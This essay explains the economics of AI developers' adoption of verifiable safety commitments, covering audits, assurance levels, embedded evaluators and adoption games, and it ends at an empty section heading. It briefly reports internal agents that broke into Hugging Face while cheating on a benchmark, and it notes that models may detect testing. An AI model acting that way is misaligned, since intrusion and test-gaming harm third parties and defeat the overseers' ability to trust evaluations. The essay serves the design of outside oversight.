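# Incentives for AI Developers to Adopt Verifiable Safety Commitments

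## What makes a safety commitment verifiable?

A safety commitment is an AI company's public statement of what it will do to keep its systems from causing serious harm. The commitments that draw the most attention come from frontier developers, which train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. These companies have promised, for instance, to test new models for dangerous abilities and to hold back models whose safeguards are not ready. Some developers let outsiders investigate whether they keep such promises, while others publish promises without allowing this, or make none.

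*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of December 2025, outside assessments of frontier developers differed substantially in scope, access and rigour, and that only a few developers volunteered for most of them. This variation is puzzling, because the developers sell similar products to overlapping sets of customers and face much the same risks. Written pledges do not reduce it much. In late September 2026, executives of six companies signed a White House document with a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported. That wording covers both two weeks of testing over the internet and a team based in the developer's offices.

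Two ideas from the economics of competition might explain why some AI developers accept outside checks on their safety commitments and others don't. One is that becoming a frontier developer costs so much that few firms can do it, which changes what each has to gain or lose from scrutiny. The other is strategic substitution, in which one firm's acceptance of outside checks may reduce what the next firm gains by doing the same. Firms may instead copy each other, differ in ways that determine their choices regardless of competition, or respond mainly to law and their leaders' convictions. Researchers need to define what counts as accepting a check before they can judge between these explanations.

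### Promise, practice and check

A developer might promise to test every new model for dangerous capabilities before release. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment describes the usual form of such promises as if-then commitments, an idea he helped develop: if a model has capability X, the developer must delay it until mitigations Y are in place. His worked example of X is the ability to talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon.

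The promise in a safety commitment is only the published statement. The practice is what the staff then do: they choose test questions, try to get the model to perform at its best, decide what score would be alarming, and let that score govern the release. The check is whatever allows somebody outside the company to find out whether all this happened. A developer can test carefully and tell nobody, or publish a promise and skip the test in the week a rival launches. An outsider who has only the published statement can't tell whether the developer kept its promise.

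A *verifiable safety commitment* is a stated safety practice whose fulfilment an outsider can check with evidence the developer does not fully control. The statement must be specific enough that a checker could find it false. A promise to spend three weeks testing a version of the model with its refusals switched off meets this requirement, while a promise of "appropriate" testing is too vague. The definition requires only that the developer not fully control the evidence, because the developer owns the model and often the computers it runs on, so almost no evidence is entirely independent of it. Verifiability is therefore a matter of degree. *Adoption* means carrying out a verifiable practice and accepting the burden it imposes, not just announcing it.

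Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures the properties of a model or a company. A promise to test calls for both. An outsider might verify that the developer ran its tests on the promised date without knowing whether the tests were any good, which is much harder to judge. This is because, Karnofsky explains, a truly informative experiment would give determined novices a model and some equipment and see whether they produced a weapon. Nobody will run that experiment, so developers use easier proxies, such as written biology questions. Poor results on a proxy probably mean the model is not dangerous, but they may only reflect poor prompting or a lack of tools, and good results may come from the model having memorised similar questions.

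### What an outsider can establish

The least a developer can offer is a published *safety framework*, a policy linking dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. An outsider can see what the developer promised and can notice if the developer later rewrites it, but the text doesn't show that anyone ran a test.

Self-reported results go a step further. Developers usually publish them in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its behaviour and how it was tested. A reader can compare the card with the framework to see whether the promised tests appear, and a missing test is a reason for suspicion. But the developer chose every figure in the card. Brundage and colleagues found that cards often omit details of the methods used and sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them, so nobody can follow up. Even if the card is accurate, a commitment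 supported only by a system card is not verifiable in the sense above.

Third-party testing provides a different kind of evidence from a developer's own tests. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says the purposes of third-party assessment are to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement the developer's expertise, though it recommends such assessment only "where appropriate". How much a tester can find out depends on access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds. With black-box access, the tester can question the model and read its answers, sometimes along with the reasoning text that precedes them. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access is complete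 and includes the ability to train the model further. A tester with no access before release has to use the commercial product, whose guardrails can hide what the underlying model can do and whose usage limits may keep the sample too small for sound statistics.

Verification also depends on how much time testers have. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside testers, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Short windows and shallow access make false negatives more likely, where testers miss a dangerous capability that the model has. An outsider can therefore learn more from a hurried test that finds something alarming than from one that finds nothing.

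Even a thorough external test can verify only part of a developer's promise. It shows something about what the model can do, but not whether the developer ran its own tests or whether a bad result would have stopped the release. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that test results mean much outside the settings of the test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds three objections to testing only the finished model. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the procedures and controls around the model as much as on the model itself. Models may also recognise that they are being tested.

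An audit of the whole organisation covers facts that a model test leaves out. Auditors read release checklists and decision records and interview staff, so they can examine whether an alarming score would really have delayed a launch. Brundage and colleagues favour this wider view because it guards against what they call abstraction errors, in which an accurate finding about the thing examined gives a wrong picture of the company. For example, an auditor might clear the public flagship model while an internal version with fewer guardrails goes unexamined. The developer might pass its tests in March, then give the model a new tool or loosen a filter in April. Components that are safe individually may combine into an unsafe system. Or the public interface may be well defended while the model weights, the files that make up the trained model, are not, and a thief could run the stolen weights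 without the interface's safeguards.

An *embedded evaluator* is an independent assessor who works inside a developer with access to non-public systems and records. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that an outside researcher might test a model before release and report how it performed, whereas someone inside could follow its development and look into the decisions behind its behaviour. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the evaluator's job is to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. Apollo has an interest in promoting this role because it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, but a recent incident supports its case. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark.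 This happened much earlier in development than outsiders usually see a model, and no test of the final version could have caught it.

An embedded evaluator who is allowed to see few files and speak to few people can easily learn less than a visiting auditor with unrestricted access, so this sequence is not a strict ranking.

### The AI Assurance Levels

It helps to grade how much confidence a check deserves separately from the position of the person carrying it out. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They borrow the idea of stated assurance levels from fields such as financial auditing and, for the top level, from arms control verification.

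| Level | Duration and access | What auditors could detect | What could escape them | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of one system, plus some internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Capabilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
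| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; grey-box access, safety documents, decision records, interviews across departments | Sloppiness; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
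| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditors run their own tests but take the company's statements largely at face value. This gives outsiders some evidence about the model but very little about whether the developer follows its own rule. At AAL-2, outsiders can check the promise to test before release. In Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for that level, the auditors reproduced the company's internal capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. AAL-2 auditors still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. An AAL-3 audit would probably catch a developer that followed its rule for the models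 it disclosed but broke it for a large one it had never mentioned. AAL-4 is for readers, such as a rival government, who expect the company to cheat whenever it can.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. In January 2026, they judged that only AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to become achievable within months, given investment. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027, but called both dates uncertain. They were also very uncertain about the costs. The scale is most useful for showing that two developers can both truthfully claim an outside audit and mean very different things by it.

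### Conditions for credible embedding

Assurance also depends on the terms under which evaluators work. On 18 September 2026 an industry group of outside evaluators published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with more than 100 signatories. It contains five conditions:

- Evaluators must be independent. The developer may not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings, and they keep editorial control.
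- Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them disclose where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms of access, and have an unfiltered line to the board. The developer may redact only through a time-limited process and for reasons such as security, privacy or trade secrets.
- The developer may not retaliate over an unflattering finding, and evaluators need funding that would survive one.
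- Evaluators should have the same access as the developer's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff, with exceptions for customers' data.

Conditions such as the evaluator's freedom to publish and financial independence do as much to make a commitment verifiable as access does, though access tends to get more attention. If an evaluator can read every file but needs the developer's consent to publish, the developer controls what evidence the public sees. The same is true if the evaluator knows that its income next year depends on the developer.

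Many of the signatories lead organisations that would do this work, so they have a reason to ask for generous terms, but they also know where existing access falls short. Their list is not binding, and they describe it as incomplete and embedding assessors as a complement to other oversight. Tom's Guide observes that developers keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public. By November 2026, researchers were complaining that OpenAI's embedded assessors had narrower access than the company had promised, and OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations yet existed, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

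### What it costs, and how rivals change the sum

*Market entry cost* is the largely unrecoverable spending needed to become a frontier developer. *Verification cost* is the burden a developer takes on so that others can check its commitments, including staff, delay, disclosed secrets and legal exposure.

Auditors' fees may well burden developers less than the information leaks and disruption that verification can cause. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator with grey-box access might work out a model's size and design from its output probabilities, and that one who serves several developers might carry know-how between them. Longer tests also tie up staff and can disrupt a release schedule. They think safeguards from other industries can contain most of these problems, and add that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often volunteer for outside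 assessment. That inference seems too quick, because it covers only the companies that volunteered and the access they chose to grant. Developers that declined may have weighed the same benefits and drawbacks and reached a different conclusion.

Developers' decisions about adoption may also depend on each other, which game theory can describe. Suppose two developers, A and B, each earn 10 when neither adopts a verifiable practice, and that verification costs 4. Some buyers, perhaps government agencies, prefer a supplier that outsiders have checked. Their business is worth 6 to a developer if it alone adopts the practice, but only 3 to each if both do. These figures are invented, and they treat adoption as a yes-or-no choice, although the assurance levels show that it comes in degrees. Each cell lists A's profit first.

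| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 9, 9 | 12, 10 |
| **A does not adopt** | 10, 12 | 10, 10 |

A firm's *best response* is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what its rivals do. If B stays out, A's best response is to adopt, which gives it 12 instead of 10. If B adopts, A's best response is to stay out, which gives it 10 instead of 9. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which every firm is playing a best response to the others. Mutual adoption is not an equilibrium because either firm would gain 1 by withdrawing, and mutual abstention is not one because either would gain 2 by adopting. If firms don't choose at random, the only equilibria are the two outcomes in which one firm adopts and the other does not, even though the table doesn't distinguish A from B. Each is an *asymmetric equilibrium*, in which similar firms make different choices.

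The choices in this table are *strategic substitutes*, meaning that the more one firm does, the less its rivals want to do. A gains 2 by adopting if B doesn't adopt, but loses 1 if B does.

Suppose buyers come to expect every serious supplier to have outside checking. If only one company adopts it, that company recovers too little of the cost and its rival faces awkward questions, so each earns 9. If both adopt it, confidence in the whole industry grows and each earns 11.

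| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 11, 11 | 9, 9 |
| **A does not adopt** | 9, 9 | 10, 10 |

These choices are *strategic complements*, which means that when one firm does more, its rivals want to do more too. A gains 2 from adopting if B also adopts, but loses 1 if B stays out. There are now two equilibria: both firms adopt, or neither does. Two firms can be stuck not adopting even though both would prefer that both adopt, because neither gains by adopting alone.

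Brundage and colleagues make arguments that fit each table. They expect audits to set a developer apart when governments and regulated industries choose a supplier, an advantage that seems to shrink as more developers are audited. They also expect confidence in the industry to rise as more firms take part. Arguments like these can't show which effect is larger.

Adoption choices are strategic substitutes or complements depending on how a developer's gain from adopting changes when a rival adopts, whether or not that gain is positive. If verification in the first table cost 2 instead of 4, A would gain 4 by adopting alone and 1 by adopting alongside B, so both firms would adopt. If it cost 7, A would lose 1 by adopting alone and 4 by adopting alongside B, so neither would adopt. The choices are strategic substitutes at all three costs because B's adoption always lowers A's gain by 3. So if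 every developer in an industry adopts, or none does, that doesn't rule out strategic substitution. A mixture of adopters and abstainers doesn't prove it either, since two developers with different verification costs could produce the same mixture without responding to each other.

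## Why might only some of a group of similar developers adopt?

An example with two firms is enough to show how one company's adoption can deter another's. But frontier AI has more than two developers, and in a larger group we need to explain why some adopt and the rest don't. One approach is to treat adoption like entry into a market. A firm pays to join the group of adopters, and joining may be worthwhile for only a limited number of firms.

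### Five identical firms

Suppose n firms are identical, and each pays a cost F if it adopts a verifiable practice. Let V(k) be the value of adoption to each adopter, before that cost, when k firms adopt. It is the difference between what a firm earns as one of k adopters and what it would earn by staying out while the other k − 1 adopt. Rivals that adopt can take customers from a firm that stays out, so V(k) includes the value of winning those customers back.

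An outcome with k* adopters is a Nash equilibrium if no adopter wants to leave, which requires V(k*) ≥ F, and no refuser wants to join, which requires V(k* + 1) < F. If V falls with every extra adopter, making the choices strategic substitutes, only one number of adopters can satisfy both conditions. Nobody adopts if F > V(1), and everybody adopts if V(n) ≥ F.

Suppose there are five developers, and some buyers will deal only with suppliers that outsiders have checked. These buyers' business is worth 120 in total and is split equally among the k developers that adopt, so each gets V(k) = 120/k. A lone adopter gets 120, two get 60 each, three get 40, four get 30 and five get 24. (The figures are invented and are not estimates of real verification costs.) If adopting costs 35, three firms adopt, because 40 ≥ 35 > 30. Each of the three gains 5, while a fourth would pay 35 for business worth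 30. If adopting costs 50, only two adopt, because 60 ≥ 50 > 40.

The number of adopters changes in jumps as the cost falls. The cost could fall from 40 to 31 without any new firm adopting, and a further fall to 30 would then bring in a fourth. An observer who saw only the first fall might wrongly conclude that cost has no influence on adoption.

Whether every firm adopts also depends on the size of the industry. At an adoption cost of 35, the same buyers support three adopters whether the industry has five firms or fifteen. If it has three, all of them adopt, even though each one's adoption still lowers what the others gain. Very high entry costs could therefore lead to universal adoption in a game of strategic substitutes by keeping the industry small.

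### Which firms adopt

Nothing in this game determines which three of the five firms adopt, because all ten possible trios are equilibria. The two firms that refuse are identical to the adopters, and would have adopted if two of the adopters had refused. In this model, then, refusing is not a sign that something is wrong with a firm or that it has something to hide.

The order in which firms decide can determine which of them adopt. If they decide one after another and can see what earlier firms did, the first three adopt and the last two refuse. If they all decide at once, more or fewer than three may adopt. In the equilibrium where every firm behaves the same way, each adopts with a probability of about 68%, the point at which adopting and refusing pay equally well on average. Exactly three firms then adopt only about 32% of the time. Four or five adopt about half the time, and every adopter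 then loses money. So a developer might adopt, find that too many others have done the same, and withdraw, even though its costs and its views about safety haven't changed.

Identical firms can adopt at different times even when all of them eventually adopt. *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum, 1981) shows that firms adopt a cost-reducing innovation in sequence when its value falls with the number of firms already using it, even though the firms are identical and know exactly what it is worth. The result holds even with infinitely many firms.

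*The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) sets out Reinganum's two-firm case. Each firm earns P0 a year before anyone adopts, PL if it is the only adopter, PF if only its rival has adopted, and P2 once both have. The first adopter gains PL − P0 a year, which Reinganum assumes is more than the second adopter's gain of P2 − PF. The cost of adopting falls over time, quickly at first and then more slowly. A firm that waits gives up the yearly gain, but it saves interest on the cost and pays a lower cost later. It adopts when the yearly saving from waiting has shrunk to the size of the yearly gain, and the firm with more to gain reaches that point sooner. If the first adopter gains 6 a year, the second gains 3, and the cost falls steadily by half every year, the second adopts one year after the first, whatever the interest rate.

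In Reinganum's model, the first adopter earns more than the second because firms commit to their adoption dates in advance. Hoppe reports that Fudenberg and Tirole dropped this assumption in 1985 and found that firms then try to adopt before each other. This moves the first adoption earlier until adopting first is no more profitable than adopting second.

Economists have disagreed about whether staggered adoption is strategic. Quirmbach (1986), in *The Diffusion of New Technology and the Market for an Innovation*, argued that it happens because later adoptions bring lower benefits and have lower costs, and that strategic behaviour is not essential. In the example of the buyers with 120 to spend, a single owner of all five developers would have only one of them checked, since one checked supplier wins the whole 120 for a cost of 35. With separate owners, three are checked, because each firm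 wants a share of business that would otherwise go to a rival. A mixture of adopters and refusers can therefore arise with or without competition, which changes only the proportions.

### When adopters attract more adopters

With strategic complements, the gain from adopting, V, instead rises with the number of adopters, k. Suppose V(k) = 10k and the cost is still 35. If no developer has adopted, none wants to go first, because the first adopter would gain only 10 at a cost of 35. If all five have adopted, each comes out 15 ahead, so none wants to leave. No adoption and full adoption are therefore both equilibria.

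Three adopters would not be an equilibrium in this case. Each would gain 30 at a cost of 35 and would want to leave, while each refuser would want to join, since a fourth adopter gains 40. If the three stay until a fourth joins, the fifth follows and everyone is better off. If they leave first, adoption collapses. Hoppe notes that when a technology becomes more valuable as more firms use it, each firm may have a reason to wait until more eager firms have adopted. Identical firms whose choices are complements therefore tend to all adopt or all refuse, and a lasting split among them would be evidence against this version of the game.

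Adoptions can also be complements at first and substitutes later in the same industry. The first couple of audits might teach buyers to ask for them, after which each newly audited supplier only splits the same business among more firms. Suppose the gain is 25 for a lone adopter, 45 each for two, 40 for three, 30 for four and 24 for five, and the cost is still 35. It is an equilibrium for no firm to adopt, and also for any three to adopt. If one firm adopted and persisted despite the initial loss, two more would follow. If a fourth then adopted with outside funding, one of the other three would stop being audited.

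The effect may also differ between groups of customers. *Multimarket Oligopoly*, by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, introduced the terms strategic substitutes and strategic complements, and showed that a firm's actions in one market can change its rivals' behaviour in another by altering marginal costs there. A developer that pays for an audit to win government contracts can show the same report to banks and hospitals at almost no extra cost. Rivals' audits might make that report less valuable to government buyers, who compare suppliers directly, and more valuable to banks that are still deciding whether to trust any AI company.

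### Three adopters without any interaction

Developers can also split when none of them cares what the others do. Suppose adoption is worth 40 to every firm, however many adopt, but private costs differ: 15 for firm A, 25 for B, 35 for C, 45 for D and 60 for E. Perhaps A already keeps the records an auditor would want, and E has more secrets to protect. A, B and C adopt, and D and E refuse. Hoppe describes a 1999 model by Götz that also rules out strategic interaction and still predicts that larger firms adopt sooner.

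If the same five firms compete for the fixed pool of business, so that V(k) = 120/k, then A, B and C adopt. With three adopters, each gets 40, which exceeds C's cost of 35. D stays out because a fourth adopter would get 30 and D's cost is 45. This is the only equilibrium, since with any other set of adopters at least one firm would gain by changing its decision. Economists have found more general conditions under which differences between firms leave only one equilibrium. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Espín-Sánchez, Parra and Wang, who gave conditions for a single equilibrium in entry games with private information by ordering the firms by competitive strength.

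Mild complementarity leads to the same three adopters. If V(k) = 28 + 4k, each of the three gains 40, and D would gain 44 by joining them, just below its cost of 45.

So even an observer who knew every firm's cost and which firms had adopted could not tell whether the firms were responding to one another.

Differences between adopters and non-adopters are also easy to find after the fact. If three of five developers adopt, there is a one-in-ten chance that they will rank as the top three on a characteristic unrelated to adoption. Someone who checks ten such characteristics, all independent of each other, has about a 65% chance of finding at least one that fits perfectly. With so few developers, it proves little that the adopters are the older companies or the ones with more government customers.

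Some firms that refuse to adopt may only be waiting for information. Suppose adoption costs 35 and is worth 60 if buyers care about outside checks, but 10 if they don't. A firm that thinks there is a 60% chance that buyers care expects to gain 5 by adopting now. If a rival goes first and its experience shows whether buyers care, the firm can adopt only if they do, for an expected gain of 15 before allowing for the delay. Each firm would therefore like the other to go first. Mariotti analysed a waiting game of this kind in 1992, and Hoppe reports that the game's equilibrium includes some probability that nobody ever adopts.

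When some developers adopt and others wait, the split may look permanent even though it is temporary. The basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking, dates from 1949, but Hoppe notes that no major American producer used it until 1964. It accounted for only 12.2% of US steel capacity in 1968, but 80% by 1980. An observer in 1968 could easily have concluded that most steelmakers had rejected the furnace, when they were just slow to adopt it.

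### What a subsidy to one firm would reveal

These explanations lead to different predictions when something changes for only one firm. Suppose a government pays 20 towards firm D's verification, which reduces D's cost from 45 to 25 and leaves the other firms' costs unchanged.

| Effect of a rival's adoption on a firm's gain | Gain to each of k adopters | Adopters before | Adopters after |
|---|---|---|---|
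| None | 40 | A, B, C | A, B, C, D |
| Lowers it | 120/k | A, B, C | A, B, D |
| Raises it slightly | 28 + 4k | A, B, C | A, B, C, D |

With no interaction, D joins and no other developer changes its decision. With a fixed pool of business, D joins and C leaves, because four adopters would get 30 each and C's cost is 35. The government has then paid 20 and the industry still has three adopters. The most distinctive prediction of strategic substitution is that helping one developer can push out another.

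Complementarity is harder to detect this way. D's adoption raises E's gain from joining from 44 to 48, but E's cost is 60, so E stays out, just as it would if the firms' decisions were independent. In the steeper game, where V(k) = 10k and every firm's cost is 35, a subsidy that brought in one firm would attract no others, since a second adopter would gain only 20. If subsidies brought in three firms, the other two would follow, and the government could then stop paying.

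Weak substitution can also go unnoticed. If D's arrival had lowered each adopter's gain from 40 to 37, C would have stayed. So if no other firm changes its decision, the firms may have no effect on each other, or the effect may be too small to change their decisions.

### How economists tested it on internet providers

Economists can rarely hand out such subsidies, so they look for the same decision repeated in many separate markets. *Coordination versus differentiation in a standards war* (Augereau, Greenstein and Rysman, 2006) studies such a decision in dial-up internet access. In 1997, two groups of equipment makers brought out modems that could download data at up to twice the previous speed. One group used a standard from US Robotics and the other a standard from Rockwell. The standards performed equally well but were incompatible, so customers whose internet provider used the other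 standard got only the old speed.

Providers compete with their neighbours, and one way to stand out is to offer a standard the neighbours lack. This gives them a reason to choose different standards, although many people in the industry expected them to settle on a single one because customers would benefit. That expectation implies that their choices would be strategic complements, with each provider following its neighbours.

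Augereau and colleagues could compare the two forces because the country had many small, partly overlapping markets. Customers almost always used a provider within their local calling area to avoid long-distance charges. The study covered more than 2,200 providers in 2,300 calling areas.

In a simple first comparison, Augereau and colleagues found that providers in the same town split evenly between two standards more often than they would by chance. If two providers choose randomly and independently between equally popular standards, they pick different ones half the time. With four providers, a two-two split happens 37.5% of the time. More even splits than chance predicts suggest that providers avoid each other's choices, while fewer suggest that they copy them.

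A surplus of splits isn't conclusive, because providers may influence one another's choices and the raw pattern doesn't show who responded to whom. Augereau and colleagues therefore also estimated a game in which each provider chooses without knowing everything about its rivals. Providers covered different sets of calling areas, so they faced different populations and competitors, and the researchers used this variation to predict how many rivals each provider would face. The providers differed enough that the estimated game typically had a single equilibrium, which avoided the problem of ten equally good trios. In every version, a provider was less likely to adopt a technology as more of its competitors adopted it.

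The finding is more convincing because the most likely source of error would hide an aversion to copying. If a town's residents already owned one kind of modem, its providers would tend to make the same choice. Augereau and colleagues also tried several methods of accounting for local conditions and provider characteristics that they couldn't observe.

Because the providers wanted to differ from one another, neither standard had won after a year, and sales were well below what the market could have supported. Sales picked up only after the International Telecommunication Union introduced a third standard, incompatible with both, which the industry quickly accepted.

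The modem case is good evidence that substitution can prevail even in an industry where insiders predicted the opposite, so a plausible argument that developers will copy each other's audits is little evidence that they will. The case is weaker evidence about verification, because the providers in the study were choosing between two equally good standards. A provider that avoided its rival's choice still had something equivalent to sell, whereas a developer that refuses an audit isn't necessarily offering customers a different one. The closest parallel would be two developers choosing between competing kinds of assessment.

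Augereau and colleagues add that press accounts at the time mostly covered what firms announced, not what they deployed in each area. AI developers are also hard to study because what they announce can differ from what they adopt.

### Why the same test is difficult with AI developers

There are few frontier developers, and most of them sell in what is close to one worldwide market. Researchers therefore can't compare many separate markets, as they could with 2,300 calling areas.

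*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey, describes research showing that when similar markets settle into different equilibria, researchers can use the differences to identify whether firms' choices discourage or encourage each other. The choices look like substitutes if one firm adopts in some towns and its rival adopts in others, but seldom both in the same town. They look like complements if both adopt in some towns and neither does elsewhere. Researchers still have to rule out hidden differences between the towns, such as wealthier customers where both adopted. A single market provides only one outcome, so they can't make this comparison.

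The strength of the interaction can stay uncertain even with unlimited data. *Constraint Qualifications in Partial Identification* (2019) illustrates this with a two-firm game. Each firm has some inclination, hidden from the researcher, to enter a market, and suffers a loss if its rival enters too. For some inclinations, either firm could be the only entrant, and the theory doesn't determine which.

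Suppose two firms' inclinations to enter a market are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that across a huge number of markets, both firms enter in 25% of cases and each enters alone in 37.5%. These figures would result if each firm loses 0.5 when the other enters, and each is the one to enter in half the cases where either could enter alone. They would also result if firm 1 loses 0.6, firm 2 loses 0.375, and firm 1 is the one to enter in all such cases. More data of the same kind would not help decide between these two explanations.

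*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes a remedy, developed by Tamer (2003) and Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), of reporting the whole range of values consistent with the data instead of a single estimate. The entry games in that paper and in *Constraint Qualifications in Partial Identification* also assume that a rival's entry never helps a firm. That is reasonable for shops competing for the same customers, but for AI developers it would rule out the possibility that adoption spreads from one to another, which is half of what needs testing.

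Watching a few developers over time might make up for the lack of separate markets, but common shocks, which affect all the firms at once, make their behavior hard to interpret. The six companies whose executives signed the White House document may each have joined because the others did, as would be expected if their decisions were strategic complements, but a single invitation from the government would explain the signatures just as well. The intrusion at Hugging Face in July may also have made outside checks more attractive to every developer. Because common shocks push firms toward the same choice, they can look like complementarity or hide real substitution.

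A better test would use an event that changed the burden of verification for only one developer. A court settlement that required one company to accept an auditor might work, since researchers could then watch whether its rivals relaxed their own arrangements. But the rivals might instead see the settlement as a warning and tighten those arrangements. How developers react to changes in each other's pledges is still more informative than a count of adopters, provided researchers can separate these reactions from responses to news that reached everyone.

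No published study appears to estimate an adoption game from AI developers' own decisions. The closest work is theory and laboratory experiments, and it deals more with safe development than with verification.

*To regulate or not* (2019) models teams that choose in each round between safe and unsafe work. Unsafe teams are faster and take a larger share of the market, but they risk exposure, which leaves them with nothing. As more teams choose safety, one part of a safe team's earnings falls, because more safe teams divide the market when the unsafe ones lose their share. Another part rises, because the safe teams have fewer fast rivals. These two effects alone don't show whether the teams' safety choices are substitutes, complements or a mixture of both, because a team deciding whether to switch also considers what it would earn by staying unsafe, and an unsafe team also does better when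 its rivals slow down.

In one example, five teams compete in a market worth 120 a round, unsafe teams work twice as fast as safe ones, and there is an even chance of exposure. Before subtracting the cost of safety, switching to safe work is worth about 55 to the first team to switch, 24 to the second, 14 to the third, 8 to the fourth and 4 to the fifth. If safety costs 10 a round, three of the five choose it. At least with these numbers, and counting only what teams earn within a round, safe choices are strategic substitutes, meaning that each team gains less from choosing safety as more of the others choose it.

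The experimental evidence points against partial adoption. In one regression reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a rival's unsafe choice in one round strongly predicted that the participant would choose unsafely in the next (coefficient 0.86, standard error 0.12). The participant's own previous choice had almost no predictive value (coefficient 0.02, standard error 0.13). One would expect this pattern if unsafe choices were strategic complements, or if people retaliated whether or not it benefited them. However, the participants were playing a game, so they did not risk exposing trade secrets or delaying a release by letting someone check their work.

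## Which entry costs matter, and whom do they deter?

A developer considering outside checks has already paid one entry cost, that of building frontier models. This cost determines how many developers there are, and the cost of verification helps determine how many of them adopt the checks. The two costs differ greatly in size and may deter different companies.

### How many developers a market can support

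Economists often use the Cournot model to work out the number of firms in a market. In this model, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price adjusts until customers buy everything. Suppose N identical firms serve a market of size S, and an extra unit costs nothing to produce. If the price is 1 − X/S when total output is X, each firm produces S/(N + 1) and sells it at a price of 1/(N + 1), earning S/(N + 1)². An extra rival reduces both a firm's sales and its price, so earnings fall quickly as N rises.

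Firms enter as long as these earnings cover the market entry cost, E, so the market supports the largest N for which S/(N + 1)² ≥ E. The textbook chapter *Cournot Industry Performance* uses the same test, in which the firms present can cover their fixed costs but could not if one more entered.

Suppose S is 900. If entry costs 30, the market supports four firms, because each of four would earn 36 and each of five would earn only 25. If entry costs 80, the market supports two, because each of two would earn 100 and each of three would earn about 56. If a government then makes every firm pay 10 for verification, the entry cost rises to 40 in the first case, where the market now supports only three firms, and to 90 in the second, where it still supports two.

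This calculation assumes that firms know about the charge before they enter. Four firms that had already spent their 30 would each earn 36, pay the 10 and stay, since leaving wouldn't get the 30 back. Unrecoverable spending can therefore keep firms in a market as well as out of it. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries* examined 31 chemical products and found that, after allowing for market size and the cost of entry, products with higher sunk costs relative to variable costs had more producers. That fits a barrier to exit better than a barrier to entry. The effect is probably weaker for AI developers than for chemical makers, because frontier models go out of date quickly and developers must pay for new ones to stay at the frontier.

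### Why a bigger market may not bring in more firms

If S quadruples to 3,600 and entry still costs 30, the market supports nine firms. But the cost of entry may also rise, and John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) is the standard account of why. In some industries, technology fixes the sunk cost. A firm needs a plant of a certain size, and a larger market has room for more plants. In others, firms choose how much to sink into advertising or research to make their product more attractive. A larger market makes a better product more profitable, so they spend more, and a newcomer has to match them. If the entry cost also quadruples, to 120, the market supports four firms, the same number as before. Economists have since found evidence of this pattern in American supermarkets, where concentration stays above a certain level however large the market is.

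Frontier AI looks like an industry of this second kind, since developers choose how much to spend on training and spend more to get better models. Developers rarely publish what a training run costs, but Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. They calculated that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if that growth continued.

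A newcomer would have to pay for much more than one training run, including researchers, failed experiments and serving customers. Fundraising gives some idea of the total. California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Some of that money will pay for growth that a newcomer could postpone, so the amount raised is a rough upper limit on the cost of entry, not an estimate.

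### Why a fixed verification cost favours large firms

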